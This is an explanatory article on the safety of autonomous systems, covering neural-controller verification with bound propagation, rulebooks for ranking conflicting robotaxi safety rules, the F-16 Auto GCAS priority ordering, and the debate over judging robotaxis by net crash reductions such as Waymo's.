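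If the check succeeds, all the states in the box with values below ρ form a recoverable region for the neural controller. The method can also allow for pushes. If no push adds more than 0.1·ρ to the value in one step, a state with value ρ ends the step with a value of at most 0.9·ρ + 0.1·ρ = ρ, so no sequence of such pushes can move the robot out of the region. The gameplay filter lacks a proof of this kind.

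The box contains infinitely many states, so the tool calculates bounds that hold for all of them at once. Suppose it has to show that x² − x + 0.3 is positive for every x from 0 to 1. If it bounds each term separately, x² is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, so the sum is at least −0.7, which doesn't prove that the sum is positive. But the curve x² never goes below the straight line x − 0.25. Replacing x² with this line gives x − 0.25 − x + 0.3 = 0.05, so the original expression is always at least 0.05.

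Alpha-beta-CROWN does this for each operation in the controller, the certificate and the robot's equations of motion, and combines the lines into one bound. If the bound is too loose, it splits the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half, handling tens of thousands of boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. It also searches for counterexamples. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

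*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) used similar bounds to verify neural barrier functions for six small systems. The easiest took 1.7 seconds, compared with more than ten minutes for an older solver. The hardest took 36 minutes, and the program had to check about 3 million regions, which were smallest where the safety condition only just held.

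### How far verification is from a humanoid

The largest systems that researchers have verified this way are much smaller than a walking robot.

| System | State variables |
|---|---|
| Braking car in the first section | 2 |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 |
| Largest systems with exactly verified neural Lyapunov functions, by late 2026 | 6 to 12 |
| Four-legged robot | 36 |
| Humanoid with 28 joints | 68 |

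The range of 6 to 12 comes from *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (Malik, Tariq and Akhtar, 2026). *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) includes a neural controller for the planar drone whose proof leaves out only a tiny area around the target.

Even with only six variables, a method may find only a small part of the true safe region. For a four-variable vehicle, Malik and colleagues' method covered 72 to 83% of the region they found by simulation, depending on the path. For the six-variable planar drone, it covered 19%, and they had proved only an inner part of that 19%.

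The number of state variables is a far bigger obstacle than the size of the neural network. The largest network that Vertovec and colleagues verified had three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, and the gameplay filter's fallback has three layers of 256. Halving the range of each variable once gives 4,096 boxes for 12 variables, 69 billion for 36 and about 3 × 10²⁰ for 68. At the speed of Vertovec and colleagues' hardest case, checking those boxes would take 3 seconds, a year and a half, and over 6 billion years. These times only illustrate the growth, because the graphics processor was an old one and a good tool does not need to split every variable.

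Contact with the ground adds another difficulty. Alpha-beta-CROWN needs equations of motion written in operations it can bound, such as sums, products and sines. Nguyen and colleagues used an off-the-shelf physics simulator as a black box, so applying alpha-beta-CROWN would first require rewriting the simulator's model of contact between feet and ground in such operations.

*SCORE* (2026) describes sound certification of large, densely connected systems as infeasible and proposes a statistical substitute. It searches for the states where the Lyapunov condition comes closest to failing, then uses extreme value statistics to estimate how bad the worst state could be. The result is a level of confidence, and it is reliable only if the search sampled the dangerous states well.

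A more modest aim would be to prove only that the low stance is safe. Nguyen and colleagues chose it by experiment, so even a simulated win ends in a state that nobody has proved safe. In that stance the feet stay planted, so the contacts don't change, and on flat ground the robot's location and heading don't matter. That leaves 33 variables, still almost three times as many as in the largest verified systems.

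## Ranking conflicting safety requirements to choose a fallback

When a legged robot can't avoid falling, a specification that forbids every fall doesn't help choose where it should fall. The same problem arises for a robotaxi with a fault when stopping anywhere it can reach would break some rule. Its designers need a way to express which violation is least bad.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed *rulebooks* in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, and used them on the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules that measure how serious each violation is, with the rules ranked only where people agree on their order.

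### Rules with degrees of violation

Each rule assigns a number to every possible outcome, where an outcome includes the movements of everyone nearby. Zero means the outcome complies with the rule, and a higher number means a worse violation.

How a rule measures violations matters once a car has to break it. Suppose a speed-limit rule returns 1 for any speeding. A car that has to exceed the limit for two seconds then scores no worse if it keeps speeding for a minute. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest counting the time above the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still scores better if it brakes.

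Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. For example, if a car can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a double line, crossing is better as long as the collision rule ranks above the line rule. With a complete ranking, the comparison works like alphabetical order, in that the highest-ranked rule on which two outcomes differ determines which is better. Researchers call the search for the best path under such a ranking *minimum-violation planning*.

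### Incomparable options

Suppose a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane. The car can wait behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane line to leave more space. Everyone agrees that getting stuck is the worst violation and that extra distance matters least, but nobody has ranked keeping clear of obstacles against staying in the lane.

Both ways of passing are better than waiting. Squeezing past violates the clearance rule and crossing the line violates the lane rule, and neither rule ranks above the other. The two options are therefore *incomparable* rather than equally good. Squeezing past is shorter, but that would decide the choice only if the options were equally good. The car crosses the line if people rank clearance first and squeezes past if they rank lane keeping first. Censi and colleagues' planner produced both paths when they changed the ranking.

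Mathematicians call a ranking that leaves some rules unranked against each other a *partial order* (strictly a preorder here, because rules can also share a rank). These gaps let a regulator fix a few priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. Censi and colleagues proved that a manufacturer can rank the unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank or add new rules at the bottom without reversing any preference the regulator has set. Adding a rule higher up could reverse one of those preferences.

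In one of their experiments, changing a single priority changes which vehicle the car hits and how fast. The planner suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s and may brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it will hit one of them. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane because the longer path gives it more distance to slow down. If collisions that are the car's own fault rank as worse, it stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle there at a higher speed.

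### A failed sensor near a fire station

Suppose a robotaxi loses a forward sensor on a two-lane street near a fire station. It can stop in its lane, pull over 150 m ahead, or creep 300 m to a side street. Designers may have proved each manoeuvre safe under its own assumptions, but they still have to choose one.

The scores below are illustrative. They assume the car creeps at 2.5 m/s, a recovery crew takes 20 minutes to arrive, and there is a one-in-five chance that a fire engine comes out in that time. A car in the lane would delay the fire engine by five minutes, and a car at the kerb would delay it by 50 seconds.

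| Measure | Stop in lane | Pull over | Side street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk: crashes per 100,000 such failures | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Obstruction: average delay to a fire engine | 60 s | 10 s | 0 s |
| Passenger exposure: time in the traffic lane | 20 min | 1 min | 2 min |
| Rule-breaking: time stopped illegally | 20 min | 20 min | 0 min |

Suppose people agree that collision risk and obstruction both matter more than the other two measures but do not rank them against each other. All three options are then incomparable, because each option that causes less delay carries more collision risk. The rulebook still rules out driving 2 km to the passengers' destination, which would carry more collision risk than the side street without reducing delay any further.

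If collision risk ranks first, the car stops in its lane. This order is reasonable because a car with a failed sensor might hit someone at any moment, while a fire engine may never come. If obstruction ranks first, the car creeps to the side street. This order is also reasonable because a fire crew may be on its way to save several people.

Neither order selects pulling over, although many people would probably prefer it. In a strict ranking, three extra crashes in 100,000 outweigh any delay to a fire engine. Designers can relax the ranking by adding a tolerance. If collision risk counts as a violation only above 5 in 100,000, neither stopping in the lane nor pulling over violates the collision requirement, and pulling over is chosen because it causes the shorter delay.

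They can also give the two measures equal rank and combine them in a weighted sum. Pulling over is then the best option if people consider one crash as bad as about 70 to 460 total hours of fire engine delay. This makes the tradeoff explicit, but someone has to justify the chosen weight.

### The F-16's automatic fly-up

The US Air Force has flown with a ranked set of safety requirements since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, for example because the pilot has lost consciousness. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, list its three requirements in order of priority:

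1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not keep the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

If preventing a collision might violate either of the first two requirements, the system stays inactive. Collision prevention ranks last even though it is the system's purpose. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an open-source version for other aircraft, gives a practical reason for this order. Pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, and it then can't protect them. An unnecessary fly-up can also distract or disorient a pilot.

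Earlier systems only warned pilots, so they had to leave them time to react. If a jet is descending at 150 m/s and the pilot needs two seconds, the warning has to come 300 m higher than an automatic recovery would. Many warnings were therefore unnecessary, and pilots learned to ignore them.

Auto GCAS instead waits until almost the last moment. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares this path with the highest points on a terrain map. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the system carries out the manoeuvre. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the main controller, the manoeuvre is the fallback, and the terrain comparison is the switch. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) formally defines "as late as possible". The recovery must use the strongest permitted command, and the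 aircraft's closest approach to the ground must just reach the edge of a set keep-out zone, because staying further away would mean the system had acted too early.

The ranking also determines when the system does nothing. According to the detailed requirements in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a supporting subsystem has failed, because a fly-up could do harm in these conditions. It must also stay inactive during landings, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

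The system has a very good record. In testing, it performed 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The FAA VAIL Project reports that no F-16 had flown into the ground under control in the more than eight years since the Air Force installed the system. Such accidents used to cause 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, so luck probably doesn't explain their absence.

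The same ranking would not work for a robotaxi. When Auto GCAS stays inactive, a pilot is usually still flying the aircraft. A driverless car with a failed sensor has no driver to rely on, and even stopping where it is can do harm. The Air Force could also choose the ranking itself because it owns the aircraft and employs the pilots, whereas a robotaxi's fallback affects people who never agreed to the ranking.

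### More than a low average risk

The car industry's main standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Developers often simplify this to having fewer crashes than human drivers. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that having fewer crashes is necessary but not sufficient.

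One reason is that the total can fall while risk shifts onto other people. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 20 of them pedestrians, and robotaxis would kill 50, 40 of them pedestrians. Deaths would fall by half, but twice as many pedestrians would die. The choice near the fire station can shift risk in the same way. Stopping in the lane is best for people close to the car, but it puts people waiting for the fire engine at greater risk.

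Koopman and Widen also want computer drivers to meet the standard of care that the law expects of people. Courts judge the act that caused the harm, and having saved 1,000 lives does not excuse someone for killing another person. Under that standard, a car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian has driven negligently even if its fleet has halved the number of deaths. Koopman and Widen want computer drivers to obey traffic rules too, and argue that companies that dislike a rule should lobby to change it. One manufacturer had to recall driving software that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

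If robotaxis have automatic emergency braking and most older cars do not, the braking may account for the robotaxis' whole improvement in average safety while the computer driver makes the car less safe. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) turns these objections into a definition. A system has acceptable safety if it meets all its *safety constraints*. These constraints come from the people the system affects, and they limit risk or other aspects of the system. Low total risk would normally be one constraint, and others could limit the risk to pedestrians or require the car to leave the traffic lane when a fire engine approaches. Losses include harm to society, such as a blocked emergency service, and a loss counts no matter who is to blame.

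Under this definition, constraints determine whether a company may put its cars on the road, so the company cannot offset breaking one by doing well on another. The rulebook is for choosing what a car should do when it cannot satisfy every rule. The two complement each other, because regulators could require a company to show both that conflicts are rare and that its cars resolve them in an acceptable order.

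### The case for counting harm

The opposing view is that the choice should depend on measured reductions in harm. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than by a viral video or a single incident, Smart Cities Dive reported. Delaying a safer technology also leads to deaths, even though nobody can identify the people it would have saved.

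The evidence for this view has become much stronger since 2024. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published an independent study, *Rise of the Machines*. IIHS's announcement, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities (1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06), counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The study covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that crashes with injuries were 81% lower. Waymo did slightly worse only in Austin, where the sample was small.

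Waymo's own figures cover 271 million miles up to June 2026. Compared with average human drivers on similar streets, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries (841 fewer) and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

These data also answer several of Koopman and Widen's concerns, at least for Waymo:

- **Risk shifted onto others.** Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.
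- **Cautious driving that causes rear-end crashes.** IIHS found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones.
- **Risk subsidy.** An insurance study of 25.3 million miles compared Waymo with the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance. Bodily injury claims were 90% lower, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

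TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that the human average includes drunk and tired drivers, so the figures do not show how Waymo compares with an attentive driver. TechSpot also reports that a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, but Waymo's rate of crashes in the dark could still be lower. If 30% of the human crashes and 60% of Waymo's had been in the dark, humans would have had about 1.2 such crashes per million miles and Waymo about 0.8. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) likewise notes that its comparison of the mix of crash types does not measure crash rates.

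Deaths are still hard to compare because the expected number is so small. At the US average of one death per 74 million miles that Koopman and Widen cite, human drivers would cause between three and four deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. Koopman notes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that past averages also provide little evidence about the next software update. He calls avoiding an increase in net harm "table stakes".

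The evidence is strong enough to conclude that keeping Waymo's cars off city streets would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. But Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touched the car, so it leaves out delays such as an ambulance stuck behind a stopped robotaxi. People who judge safety by net harm could count such delays if companies reported them. Even then, an average would not justify leaving a known fault unrepaired, and a car with a failed sensor could not use it to decide where to stop.

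### From fifteen rules to two hundred

In 2019, nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including "do not scare farm animals", sorted into about a dozen priority groups.

Later systems have rule counts closer to the smaller number. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) uses 25 rules in a planner that repeatedly optimises the next stretch of driving. The highest-priority rules protect pedestrians and cyclists. One of them sets a minimum distance of 0.5 m, which a strictness factor of 1.25 raises to 0.625 m. Two of the 25 rules measure only how closely the car follows a recorded human drive, so the total score partly measures imitation. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using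 Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines a strict ranking with a form of the temporal logic that the Munich group uses for traffic law.

Instead of ranking rules, a system can give them exceptions. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system by Manas and Paschke in which the basic rule forbids crossing a solid line and an exception allows it, with caution, to get around a stalled vehicle. This structure is familiar from law, and it lets a monitor distinguish justified violations from unjustified ones. However, someone has to foresee each exception, while a ranking also applies to situations nobody listed.

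### Who sets the order

Censi and colleagues wrote that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability. They wanted an informed public debate to come first, with human safety at the top of the ranking and almost everything else open to discussion.

Even the highest-ranked requirements are contested. Koopman and Widen cite the ethics commission that advised the German government in 2017. It rejected offsetting one life against another but allowed that reducing the number of innocent victims might sometimes be justified. Koopman and Widen themselves suggest, as an interim rule, that once a car is likely to hurt someone, it may try to reduce the harm but may not choose a manoeuvre that endangers anybody who was not already at risk. The car could not, for example, swerve away from a tree and into a pedestrian, even to save several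 passengers.

Under a public ranking, manufacturers would also keep a lot of influence through their choice of measures. In the fire station example, the car pulls over if the tolerance is 5 crashes in 100,000 but stops in the lane if it is 3, even though the order of the rules is the same. Regulators would therefore have to set or approve the tolerances and units as well, just as they would need to set the parameters in RSS.

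### Whether anyone can verify the choice

A program can check whether a path keeps a safe distance by looking at that path alone. But it has to compare the path with every alternative to check that the car chose the least bad one, and the planner may never have evaluated the best alternative. Censi and colleagues acknowledge that they gloss over the verification that safety-critical rules need.

The task is much easier if designers use the ranking only to choose among a few fallbacks that they have already proved safe. A program that compares three options on four measures is very small, and an engineer could verify it completely. The switch would still have to confirm that the chosen manoeuvre's precondition is true, and a simpler fallback would have to be ready in case an assumption failed during the manoeuvre. The proof would then show that the car follows the ranking correctly, given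 the scores.

### When the scores are uncertain

The scores would still be estimates. To distinguish a risk of 1 crash in 100,000 from a risk of 4 in 100,000 by experience alone, a company would have to observe each manoeuvre in several hundred thousand sensor failures. Yet when collision risk ranks first without a tolerance for small differences, this difference alone decides which fallback the car chooses. A small error in the estimates can therefore change the choice, and the car might switch between two fallbacks as its estimates fluctuate unless designers make it commit to one.

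*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extend the method to uncertain outcomes. Any such extension must specify how to compare risks. Suppose one stopping place would certainly delay a fire engine by 70 seconds, and another has a one-in-five chance of delaying it by five minutes. The second has the lower average delay, at 60 seconds, but the first rules out a five-minute delay. A fire chief might well prefer the first, and better data could not prove that preference wrong.

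A failed sensor also makes the car's estimates worse when it has to compare its options. If the car can no longer detect whether the kerb is clear, it cannot reliably score pulling over. Designers could calculate some scores in advance, for each street and type of fault, for the car to look up. These scores would account for the fire station even if the car couldn't detect it, as long as the map was up to date.
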